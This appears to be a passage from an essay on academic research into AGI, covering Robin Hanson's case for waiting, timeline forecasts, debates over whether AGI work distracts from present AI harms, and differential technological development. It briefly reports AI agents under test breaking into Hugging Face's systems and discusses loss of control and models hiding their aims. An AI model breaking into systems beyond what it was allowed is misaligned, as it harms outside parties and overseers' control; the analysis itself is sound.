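If progress is gradual, AGI can still take 200 years on average, but the chance of an early surprise almost disappears. Suppose AGI requires n successive jumps, each taking 200/n years on average. The total still averages 200 years, but its standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) falls to 200/√n years.

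| Jumps needed | Standard deviation | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | 9.5% | 22% |
| 3 | 115 years | 0.4% | 4% |
| 10 | 63 years | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 3,600 |
| 100 | 20 years | practically zero | practically zero |

With a hundred jumps, the standard deviation is 10% of the average, which fits Hanson's remark that the journey would then take 10% more or less time than expected. In that case, people could safely leave nearly all the work to later generations.

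Hanson gave several reasons to expect gradual progress. In every field, the few papers that everyone cites account for a fairly small share of all citations. The performance of the best locomotives improved mostly in small steps from about 1800. Even AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, looked less like a jump given how much computing power it used. Hanson said he would change his mind if a new design made a system 10 or 100 times better, rather than 10% better.

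The evidence from citations is weak. Hanson noted that citations follow the same pattern in mathematics as in other fields, although one might expect some fields to depend more on big discoveries than others. Perhaps the pattern mostly reflects how academics cite each other. The engineering examples are better evidence, and the claim that large technologies improve through many small advances seems right.

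But gradual progress is only a reason to wait if AGI is far away. If the average were 12 years instead of 200, smooth progress would bring AGI in about 11 to 13 years, leaving very little time to train anyone. As Hanson acknowledged, uncertainty about the distance also acts much like lumpiness. Someone who is 90% sure that AGI is 200 years away, but thinks there is a 10% chance it is 15 years away, must accept about a 10% chance that it arrives within 20 years, however smooth the progress. His case therefore depends on being confident about the date.

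### Where the century came from

In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away. He used a method from his 2012 blog post *AI Progress Estimate*, where he guessed that his own part of AI research had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human abilities in twenty years, without noticeably speeding up. At a steady pace, the rest would take another 180 to 380 years. He also asked other researchers he met for the same estimate of their own subfields, and AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* reports that they generally gave figures below 10%.

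Hanson trusted these answers more than direct forecasts of a date because he thought people overlook obstacles when they think about distant, abstract things. A researcher who has struggled with one problem for twenty years remembers the obstacles. Hanson also pointed out that people expect AI that can do almost everything long before they expect most workers to lose their jobs, a gap that remains in the newest surveys.

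Others who used Hanson's method got very different results. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applied it to a 2016 survey of AI researchers. The answers from all respondents implied that human-level AI was 36 years away, while those from people with at least twenty years in their subfield implied 142 years. This supports Hanson's view that experience makes people more cautious. But 67% of respondents also said progress was accelerating, and if they are right, extrapolating in a straight line gives a date that is too late.

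The error can be large. Suppose savings of £1,000 double every ten years and the goal is £64,000. After thirty years they have grown to £8,000, which is 11% of the way from £1,000 to £64,000. Extrapolating in a straight line gives another 240 years, but the savings will reach the goal in another thirty. Nobody knows whether progress towards AGI follows this pattern, because nobody knows the right unit to measure it in. This is as much a problem for Hanson's forecast of a century as for any shorter forecast.

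At least one of the original answers is out of date. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogies, told Hanson that her area had come 5% of the way in twenty years. Someone later gave an OpenAI language model ten letter puzzles of the kind she had used in her research, and it solved nine. Progress is now faster than 5% every twenty years, although solving these puzzles isn't the same as reasoning by analogy as well as a person does.

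### False alarms

Hanson worried that early warnings would do harm even if the danger was real. For fifty years, he said, enthusiasts had wrongly announced that the time for space colonisation had come. When it does come, people may wait too long because they have heard so many false announcements. Warnings about robots have a similar history.

Shariatmadari (2025), in the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, lists Malthus's predictions about population and the Y2K computer bug among the catastrophes that didn't happen. He adds that Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2025 book under review, once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". But he also observes that a serial doom-monger can still be right. Past false alarms are a good reason to trust a forecaster less, but they are weak evidence about AI systems.

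Ord takes the objection seriously for a different reason. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman, was meant to illustrate what could happen early, but many news reports treated it as a firm prediction. Ord expects some people to dismiss the whole subject if 2027 passes without superhuman AI. He advises people not to make statements that would discredit them if AGI turned out to be decades away.

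Hanson proposed a smaller and quieter discussion. He thought 100 experts could make careful statements that outsiders would take seriously if 100,000 fans weren't shouting alongside them. If a pipe holds, an engineer who said it could break and should be fixed keeps her reputation, but one who said it would break soon does not. This is a good argument against confident public predictions, but not against academic research, because academics who publish methods, measurements and probabilities are closer to the experts Hanson wanted than to the fans.

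### Effort in proportion to probability

Hanson cared less about the number of AI risk researchers than about their share of everyone who thinks seriously about the future. He proposed dividing attention among scenarios roughly in proportion to their probability, adjusted somewhat for how extreme the consequences would be. He suggested a twenty-chapter book on the future with only one chapter on AI risk. He thought more attention should go to the scenario he had explored in his book *The Age of Em*, a world run by computer emulations of human brains.

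The rule has a good justification if returns to research are logarithmic. Suppose scenario i has probability pᵢ and stakes sᵢ, and Rᵢ people study it. The total value of their work is the sum of pᵢ·sᵢ·ln(Rᵢ), assuming all the scenarios are equally tractable. The best division is the one where moving a person from one scenario to another gains nothing, so pᵢ·sᵢ/Rᵢ has to be the same for all of them. Hence

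Rᵢ ∝ pᵢ·sᵢ

If the stakes are equal, effort should be proportional to probability. The factor s is Hanson's adjustment for extreme consequences, so a scenario with a 2% chance and five times the stakes deserves as many people as one with a 10% chance.

Hanson wanted to keep the adjustment small. He thought nobody could tell how extreme a scenario was before exploring it, and he doubted that AI was much worse than other futures. Human values have changed enormously over history and may keep changing, so human descendants could also come to care about things that people today would find alien. This is a fair point about slow changes in values, but it is less convincing for the scenarios that worry most people, in which everyone alive dies or loses control within a few decades.

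The rule also sets the share of effort a topic should get, not the number of people who should study it. If AGI risk deserves 5% of the effort, that means 50 people when 1,000 study the future and 5,000 when 100,000 do. Hanson said the world needs more futurists, so he could consistently want more people to study AGI even while wanting a smaller share of futurists to do so.

### Hanson's later position

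In June 2022 Hanson restated his case in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, and added an argument about control. He argued that AI systems would come from many competing suppliers and improve gradually. They would mostly help or hurt people through familiar roles, such as employer, landlord or soldier, and competition already limits the harm people do in those roles. If an AI that scheduled taxis stopped sending them to the right places, the firm would notice and replace it. An AI that took over a firm or an army would resemble a coup, which societies have long experience of preventing. For accidents that injure bystanders, he relied on legal liability and insurance.

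He also considered the fear that AI might push culture and values out of a safe range. Immigration, genetic engineering and social media have raised the same fear, so he thought people who have it should try to slow change in general.

Hanson said he was puzzled that many AI risk experts no longer expected foom but still thought the work was urgent. *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk*, a LessWrong discussion of his post, contains one reply. The commenter points out that plenty of people who expect gradual progress, such as the safety researcher Paul Christiano, still worry about AI coups, and says Hanson should identify which of their premises he rejects. The commenter is right that gradual progress doesn't rule out a loss of control. But Hanson had asked why the work should happen early, and an argument that a coup is possible doesn't by itself answer that.

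In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, which answered a magazine's question when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, he still put the median date for human-level AI at roughly 2150. He was pretty sure it wouldn't come within thirty years and offered to bet on it. Impressive demonstrations had appeared every decade since 1950, he said, and one of them had misled him into leaving graduate school for AI in 1983. He would start to worry about AI displacing humans once it earned a large share of what the economy pays to workers and machines. He also expected the world economy to double every few months after human-level AI arrived.

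In a 2023 essay, Robin Hanson still described the main fear about AI as foom, a very fast takeoff. One reader objected in *Linkpost what are reasonable AI fears by Robin Hanson 2023* that many people who worry about AI expect a slow takeoff.

### Do the conditions for waiting hold in 2026?

One of Hanson's best reasons to wait was that researchers had no concrete systems to study, which is largely no longer true. Researchers in 2026 can examine how a model works inside, test whether it deceives people, and change its training to see what happens. This is much closer to the nuclear engineers' analysis than to speculation about an unspecified machine. The work may lose some of its value if AGI needs a very different design, but it will also apply to the systems companies sell in the meantime.

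Actual failures have appeared too. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hanson had predicted that problems would show concrete signs before it was too late, so in one way the incident supports him. But by his own rule, people should start working on a problem once it shows such signs. The incident also harmed an outside company, so it is a practical test of his view that liability and insurance are enough when someone loses control of an AI.

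His claim that experienced AI researchers uniformly say "we're not close" is no longer true either. AI researchers' median estimate of when machines will outperform workers at every task is now 2042. Forecasters who follow the subject closely disagree widely.

| Forecaster | Event | Median year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% chance: 2027 to after 2050 |
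| Scott Alexander | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 50% chance: 2027 to 2045 |
| Toby Ord | AI could take over if misaligned, and doubles the rate of scientific progress | 2038 | 80% chance: 3 to 100 years away |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | – |
| Robin Hanson | Human-level AI | About 2150 | "Wide", but not within 30 years |

Alexander's figures are from *My AI Opinions* (2026), an essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Ord reports Kokotajlo's and Erdil's figures along with his own. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was bolder than any of them, saying in early 2025 that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. At the slow end, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites the economist William Nordhaus, who believes more than a century may remain.

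The forecasts in the table are for different events, and some are older than others, so the dates shouldn't be averaged. But Ord, citing the policy researcher Helen Toner, notes that "long timelines" used to mean no sign of AGI for at least thirty years, while many people with long timelines now expect it in ten or twenty. Hanson's forecast has become unusual, though not impossible.

Some recent evidence also supports those who expect slow progress. 80,000 Hours explains that more than two thirds of the improvement in "reasoning" models came from giving them more time to think, which companies can't keep increasing at the same rate without many more and faster chips. Its later review, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports a mathematical breakthrough and fast-growing revenue, but also that AI still struggles to run a business. Hanson points out that impressive demonstrations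 have misled people before.

None of this restores the case for waiting, which depends on near-certainty that AGI is far away. Someone who thinks Hanson is probably right, but gives Kokotajlo's or Alexander's view a 20% chance of being correct, still has to allow roughly a 10% chance of AGI within eight years. That is about the time it takes to train a researcher and give them some experience. Ord makes a similar point about governments in the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. One of the mistakes he lists is treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

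The signal Hanson proposed to wait for may also come too late. He wanted a system that tracks progress and shows when to start building a field. Using 20 years of ratings of how automated some 800 kinds of American job were, he had found that changes in automation had almost no effect on wages or employment. Such data are useful, and the need for them has grown. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls the usual approach of predicting automation from benchmarks "fundamentally flawed". But jobs change only after firms adopt a technology. Alexander expects adoption to be so slow that superhuman AI will probably exist before firms have finished adopting human-level AI. If so, a rise in AI's share of the economy would be a poor signal to start training students, although it would still show how quickly workers needed help.

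Several of Hanson's other arguments don't depend on the date. Confident predictions can still damage the field when they fail, and 2027 could be an early example. His rule of proportion is still a good reason for some futurists to study other scenarios, since even a likely and dangerous future shouldn't take up everyone's attention. Economists and lawyers still need to answer his arguments about competition and liability, because AI improving faster than he expected doesn't settle them.

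Ord's warning about nearsightedness still applies, particularly to research that assumes a certain company will lead or a certain government will be in power. He points out that if an AI transition happens in 2035, the leading companies, core technology and public mood could all be different. Research that would be useful whether or not these things change is a safer choice for an academic who needs five years to produce results.

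Slow work can still be useful if AGI comes fairly soon. Nilsson's plan was to start with a little money and add more as AGI approached, which didn't require knowing the date. Even Kokotajlo, whose median estimate is 2030, gives a 37% chance that AI of this kind will arrive only after January 2033. By then, a student who starts a doctorate in 2026 would have finished it and had more than a year to use it.

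## Does work on AGI draw attention from harms that AI already causes?

Critics argue that AGI takes up attention that should go to discrimination, surveillance, misinformation and lost jobs. A student who starts a doctorate on AGI in 2026, for example, won't spend those years studying how AI affects people now. The criticism became common in 2023, when hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

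The philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of fast.ai and Arvind Narayanan, who studies the effects of AI, replied to the statement on the day it came out. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, they argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. If the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they wrote, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres. The three considered it more likely that most signatories thought runaway AI would need a scientific advance that nobody can foresee. In that case, they argued, harms that people can reduce now should come first. They also asked why anyone would trust society to handle future AI if it won't do the hard work of handling present AI.

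The objection that work on AGI distracts from present harms combines three claims: that attention is scarce, so work on AGI reduces work on present harms; that talk of AGI benefits the companies building AI; and that there is better evidence for present harms than for harms from AGI. Each claim could be true without the others.

### Where the attention would come from

The Noema essay, by the computer scientist Blake Richards and three colleagues, explains most fully why attention is scarce. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can't consider every risk at once, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public debate tends to settle on a few subjects. Richards and his colleagues think that putting existential risk first may make known harms harder to deal with, but that dealing with known harms doesn't hinder efforts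 to prevent extinction.

In the magazine Undark, the law professor Ryan Calo responds to people who want to work on both AGI and the harms AI already causes. He says society can do both in theory, but money and attention are limited in practice. He adds that the word "priority" in the 2023 statement seemed to imply such limits.

Research attention is scarce, but we can't infer from that what an additional AGI researcher would otherwise have done. They might have studied biased hiring software or made chatbots faster. At the ten conferences in Silva's count, about 6.4% of the non-safety papers in 2025 were on ethics. If the conferences had accepted 500 more safety papers and dropped 500 non-safety papers at random, about 32 of the dropped papers would have been on ethics. Safety and ethics probably compete more closely than that, since the same students and funders may care about both. If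 an ethics paper were five times as likely to be dropped as any other non-safety paper, the number would be about 128. Most of the dropped papers would still have been on general machine learning.

Displacement could mean that the share of work on present harms falls, that the total falls, or that the total grows more slowly than it otherwise would have. In Silva's data, ethics papers fell from 90% of all safety and ethics papers in 2020 to 49% in 2025, but their number nearly quadrupled and they also grew as a share of all AI papers. The objection is mainly about slower growth, because ethics researchers could lose support they would otherwise have had even while their field expands. Testing for that requires estimating how many ethics papers there would have been without the interest in AGI, and nobody has a good estimate.

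### What happened after the surge of 2023

Interest in existential risk from AI rose suddenly in the spring of 2023, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. An analysis posted that year on a forum for effective altruists covered policy, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants, as well as whether concern about climate change had distracted people from other environmental problems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) relies on this analysis.

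The policy evidence is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more speculative dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that talk of extinction diverts resources, called the order "quite comprehensive". But at the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said other international and national processes were better placed to deal with present harms.

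The search analysis was meant to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from the effect of interest in AI generally. It covered 14 topics, people and organisations, nearly all of them associated with present harms. Ten showed no clear effect. Searches for the linguist Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League rose with interest in existential risk. Searches for "copyright" and "AI ethics" fell slightly, though people searched for both terms more after the surge than before it. The method assumes that nothing except interest in AI affected both kinds of search, which is surely false. Also, most people who look up copyright aren't thinking about AI. Bender, Narayanan and other critics also gained Twitter followers faster during the surge.

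The grants are more persuasive evidence. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League about $440,000 a year for three years, up from about $110,000 a year in its 2021 grant. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another group that studies present harms, rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, but gave no deadline.

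These figures make it unlikely that support collapsed immediately, but they stop in 2023, and foundations can take many months to change their priorities. They also don't measure academic research. The analysis came from someone who worked in AI governance and said they were closer to the existential-risk side, a view that many of the forum's readers presumably shared. One commenter attributed the critics' views to left-wing ideology, although others disagreed. The author disclosed this leaning and reported the unfavourable results too, so the short period covered is probably a bigger problem than bias.

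Swoboda and colleagues add an example from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They conclude that the claim of distraction is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction could occur. They aren't neutral either, since one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. But Newsom's decisions are public record, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that politicians had dropped present harms for speculative ones.

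### Testing the objection on readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the objection directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news items about AI as an existential threat, a second read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated the different risks.

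People who read about extinction became more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently become less worried about bias, misinformation or job losses. All the groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

One result did favour the objection. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment didn't reproduce it.

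The experiments are good evidence that a reader can worry about both things at once. They can't show what months of coverage would do, or how a research council with a fixed budget would respond. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts the result for individuals but treats the questions of funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open. Those questions matter most for universities, because a dean who cares about both problems still can't fund two posts with the same money.

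### What worries AI researchers

Critics of the focus on extinction often cite a University College London survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), in which only about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024. About 7.6% started the survey, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the people invited. Of these respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations.

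3,718 people wrote an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, giving each answer up to three. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, published the full list with her own account of the results. The list includes the following.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
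| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Environment | 1.3% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The open wording has the advantage of not suggesting an answer. A researcher who would write "5%" when asked for the probability of human extinction might never have raised the subject unprompted. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts surveys for asking researchers for such a probability, because this treats them as experts on the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

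But the 3% doesn't show that the other 97% dismiss existential risk. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, but worries most about criminals using it, would count under malicious use. So the low figure is compatible with the much higher estimates in the AI Impacts surveys. Most categories were also bound to be small, since there were 51. Bias got only 4.5% and environmental harm 1.3%, which doesn't mean researchers think those problems are unimportant. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, and disempowerment together total between 4% and 10%, depending on how many answers fell into more than one category. Karanam herself says the 3% figure is incomplete, since a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

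The survey's date is another limitation. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that it came before reasoning models. Some respondents might answer differently after two years of rapid progress and the break-in at Hugging Face.

O’Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers and researchers should work on risks that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones. Their survey supports working on these risks better than it supports choosing them over future ones. Researchers and the British public chose the same three leading harms from a list (disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime), so there is broad agreement that these deserve work. But the survey doesn't show where another researcher would help most, because it doesn't measure how many people already work on each problem.

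The survey is also evidence against the distraction objection, at least for researchers. It took place a year after the wave of publicity about extinction, yet only 3% of respondents named extinction. If the publicity had captured their attention, the figure would probably have been much higher.

### Whether talk of AGI serves the companies

A 2023 *Nature* editorial, excerpted by the AI Now Institute, argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The editorial also complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominates the discussion. Amba Kak, the institute's director, told *Nature* that letters from industry leaders were in effect determining "who counts as an expert in this conversation".

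Calo suggests two motives companies might have for focusing on hypothetical risks instead of current harms. Addressing bias or job losses would cost them a lot, while reducing a hypothetical risk might cost them only some workshops, vague reports and donations to sympathetic laboratories. Warning that a product could end the world is also good marketing, because it implies that the product is powerful.

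Swoboda and colleagues reply that the causes may be different. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and tobacco and energy companies did so by playing risks down. Telling the public that a product might kill everyone would be a risky way to avoid regulation. This seems right, although a company could still gain from rules that only large firms can afford to follow, and Lazar and his co-authors suspected that the industry's proposals did something similar.

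Even if the companies do benefit, that doesn't make the danger less likely, but it does mean people should be wary of relying on the companies' own accounts of it. This is a reason for more academic research on AGI, provided the companies don't fund it, because someone with no shares in an AI company is better placed to judge when a warning is mere advertising. It is also a reason to include people outside computer science, whose absence *Nature* criticized.

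### Whether present harms are better evidenced

There is clearly better evidence for present harms than for harms that AGI might cause. Researchers can count the people a facial recognition system misidentifies, change the system and count again, which they can't do with human extinction. Noema emphasizes this difference, and it is a good reason to expect work on present harms to be tractable.

The fact that AI already causes harm doesn't show that the next researcher should study those harms. Good evidence that a system discriminates is first a reason to fix it or stop using it, which may need lawyers and regulators more than further studies. Research can be more valuable where people know less, as long as they have some chance of learning something. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, quotes the editorial's call for discussion of "actual risks" in place of existential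 ones. But that wording assumes that existential risks aren't actual, which is in dispute, since a risk can be actual before any harm has happened.

The forum analysis eventually concludes that the argument about distraction is itself a distraction. It argues that if everyone agreed on how likely AI was to kill people within decades, hardly anyone would object to work on that risk if the chance were substantial, or defend the work if the chance were minuscule. This is mostly true, but people who agree on the size of a risk can still disagree about whether research would reduce it.

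### Attempts to join the two fields

In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh described two seemingly separate communities, one concerned with immediate challenges and the other with longer-term and less certain ones, and proposed building bridges between them. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought the labels themselves were part of the trouble, because "near-term" and "long-term" mix four separate choices:

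- Capabilities: whether to study present AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to study immediate effects or effects far in the future.
- Certainty: whether to study well-understood problems or speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to study harms of every size or only the largest.

The usual labels hide some combinations, such as present systems with very long-lasting effects. Automated decisions could make inequality permanent, for instance, or people could gradually stop expecting privacy. A researcher who studies this belongs to neither camp, and Prunkl and Whittlestone thought such work was neglected for that reason. The labels also lead people to argue past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni once argued against Bostrom by using a survey to show that experts didn't expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's case didn't depend on its coming soon. They disagreed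 about whether work on it was important and useful at the time.

Researchers can also connect the fields by studying how present harms could contribute to a catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing systems could make other existential risks worse. For example, a country full of AI-generated misinformation might handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly. If so, some work on present harms also reduces existential risk, though the argument is preliminary and includes no estimate of how much.

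AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers have remained fairly separate. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. By keywords, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics, and only 609 (9.5%) about both. Among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the set, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category.

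They also report that connections between the fields depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. Most of this concentration comes from the way co-authorship works in general, where a few people write with many others, because the figure was 52.9% even when Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" to authors at random. The better evidence of a gap is that only 16.9% of pairs from different fields were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels, which is a real but moderate difference. More than half of the 4,564 authors had also used keywords from both fields in their papers, so the fields don't seem completely separate.

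The study has other limits. Researchers can read and cite work by people they never write with, and the categories depend on the choice of keywords. The safety category is also much broader than Silva's, so part of the gap is between ethics and ordinary research on making models reliable. A lack of collaboration also doesn't show that one field takes resources from the other.

Roytburg and Miller recommend shared tests, joint conference sessions with reviewers from both fields, and combined methods. A shared test might require a model to resist attempts to get round its safeguards while also treating different groups of people fairly. This would expose a model that sacrifices one for the other, for instance by refusing harmless questions about a minority religion. These recommendations may be hard to carry out, however. According to *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the survey from University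 College London's Centre for Responsible Innovation, AI researchers want AI to reflect human values but don't pay attention to social science research.

### Methods that serve both, and choices that remain

Some methods serve both fields. Interpretability can help an auditor learn why a model rejects certain loan applicants, and can help a safety researcher check whether a model is hiding its aims. Ethics researchers have experience involving the people a system affects in its design, which could help safety researchers decide whose values an AI should follow. Even the Noema article, which opposes making extinction a global priority, supports research on giving AI systems a sense of ethics and on detecting manipulation, because it would be useful immediately. The article also expects everyone to agree on keeping autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

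Other cases require a choice between reducing present harms and reducing future risks. Limits on publishing powerful models might keep them away from terrorists or make an uncontrollable system less likely, but they would also make it harder for outsiders to examine models for bias, and could protect large companies from competitors. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which could be a high priority for someone concerned with present harms but do little against an AI that seeks power. A form that asks researchers how their work affects existential risk takes time they could spend checking whether their results hold up or their models reinforce prejudice.

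Academic departments often have to choose between research on current harms and research on AGI when they hire. A department with one post to fill can't hire both an expert on housing discrimination and an expert on agent foundations. It can, however, look for someone who studies how models deceive people, since that work is relevant to fraud now and to loss of control later.

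## Which kinds of AGI research should get the extra effort?

People who want more academic attention for AGI still have to choose between helping to build it, making it safe and studying its consequences.

### The case for building AGI sooner

The benefits of capability research could be large enough to justify more of it, even though it isn't neglected. Suppose AGI would add $10 trillion a year to the world economy, and 100,000 researchers would take ten years to build it. If AGI's arrival date depends only on the total years of work, one more researcher brings it forward by a hundred-thousandth of ten years, or about 53 minutes. AGI would add about $1 billion to the economy in that time, while the researcher would cost about $2 million over the decade.

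These invented numbers are generous. An academic with little computing power would probably contribute less than the average researcher, and companies that expect much of the benefit already have a reason to pay for the work. But even a hundredth of the average contribution would be worth $10 million, five times the cost.

The more serious objection is that safety researchers would also have 53 minutes less. Suppose their work would steadily lower the chance of extinction by a total of 10 percentage points over the ten years. Losing 53 minutes of it would then raise the chance of extinction by 1 in a million. If we count only the 340 million Americans and value each life at $10 million, that added risk costs $3.4 billion, over three times the benefit. The cost would equal the benefit if a decade of safety research lowered the risk by about 3 percentage points. So whether academics should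 help to build AGI depends largely on how much they expect safety research to achieve in the time left.

Faster science might also improve safety directly. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models a world in which large organisations get new technology first and small, possibly dangerous groups get it later. If technology improves by a fraction g each year and the small groups are T years behind, the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities is proportional to (1 + g)ᵀ. With a twenty-year lag, that factor is 1.49 at 2% growth and 2.19 at 4%. If AI gives small groups immediate access to half of the newest technology, the factors fall to 1.20 and 1.37, but faster growth still favours the defenders. This is a reasonable argument about terrorism, but it doesn't help much with loss of control, because the dangerous system would then be the most advanced one,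 built by a large organisation.

### Whether AGI is a good goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to the goal itself. In this position paper for ICML, a leading machine learning conference, they argue that AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose worthwhile goals. They describe six "traps":

- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word for different goals, so they never argue about which goal to pursue.
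- Supercharging bad science: vague aims are hard to test. A team can say its model shows "imagination" without checking whether the model does anything like what people mean by the word.
- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers treat the definition of intelligence as a technical matter, although it depends on which abilities people value.
- Goal lottery: luck and incentives decide what the field pursues. Researchers chase top benchmark scores because these bring money and reputation.
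- Generality debt: developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Engineers can't test a product under normal operating conditions if its makers say it works in any environment.
- Normalised exclusion: the people a system affects, and experts from other disciplines, have little say in its goals.

The paper recommends that researchers state specific goals, pursue many goals by many methods, and include more disciplines and communities in choosing those goals. This could mean spreading computing power more evenly across projects. Margaret Mitchell, one of the authors, gives the example of assistive technology in Hendrix's interview *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (2025). Such technology is meant to help a particular person do something and does not need to be general.

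Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that a better definition would make AGI a good goal for the whole field. They accept that Google DeepMind's levels avoid some of the confusion, and they can't rule out an account of AGI that avoids the traps. But they think people usually adopt AGI as a goal because they want a single vision for the field, which conflicts with pursuing many goals. They also argue that the words "intelligence" and "general" encourage hype however carefully researchers define them. If the field must have one overarching goal, they would choose benefiting people.

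The hype argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't compare research that aims at AGI with research that doesn't. Borhane Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that every problem in the section on bad science exists independently of AGI, and that many accounts of AGI were surprisingly thoughtful. So the evidence that AI research has these problems is much stronger than the evidence that aiming at AGI makes them worse.

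The position paper gives academics a good reason not to organise their field around building AGI, particularly since companies are already trying to build it. Academics still have reason to pay attention to what the companies are doing, because the companies might succeed even if their goal is badly chosen. Safety research can also meet the paper's demand for specific goals. Testing whether a model hides its aims from its developers, for example, is a clearer goal than making it generally intelligent.

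### Differential technological development

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The idea goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in 2036 and a method for controlling it in 2038. Bringing both forward by two years still leaves two years without protection, while bringing only the control method forward by three years means it arrives a year before the capability.

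Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, suggest that governments and philanthropists use the idea when they fund research. The working-paper version cites climate policy, where governments have favoured low-emission technologies over others. A protective technology can make a dangerous one safer, defend against it, or replace it. For AGI, examples could be, respectively, a tool that detects deception in a model, better computer security, and a narrow system that designs drugs but can't do much else.

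The principle only helps if people can tell protective work from dangerous work in advance and can change the order in which the results arrive. Slowing dangerous work takes coordination, which *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) expects to be difficult. The paper also gives a reason not to delay forever, which is that each further year removes less risk from AI as alignment research has diminishing returns, while other dangerous technologies may appear in the meantime. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) adds that harms may be harder to reduce once a technology is widely used, which favours scaling up slowly while safety research and institutions catch up.

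Academics can speed up protective work without anyone's agreement, but that work may not be enough. Even a good vaccine programme doesn't stop cyberattacks, for example. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because it would have to work against every kind of weapon that advanced AI might put in many people's hands.

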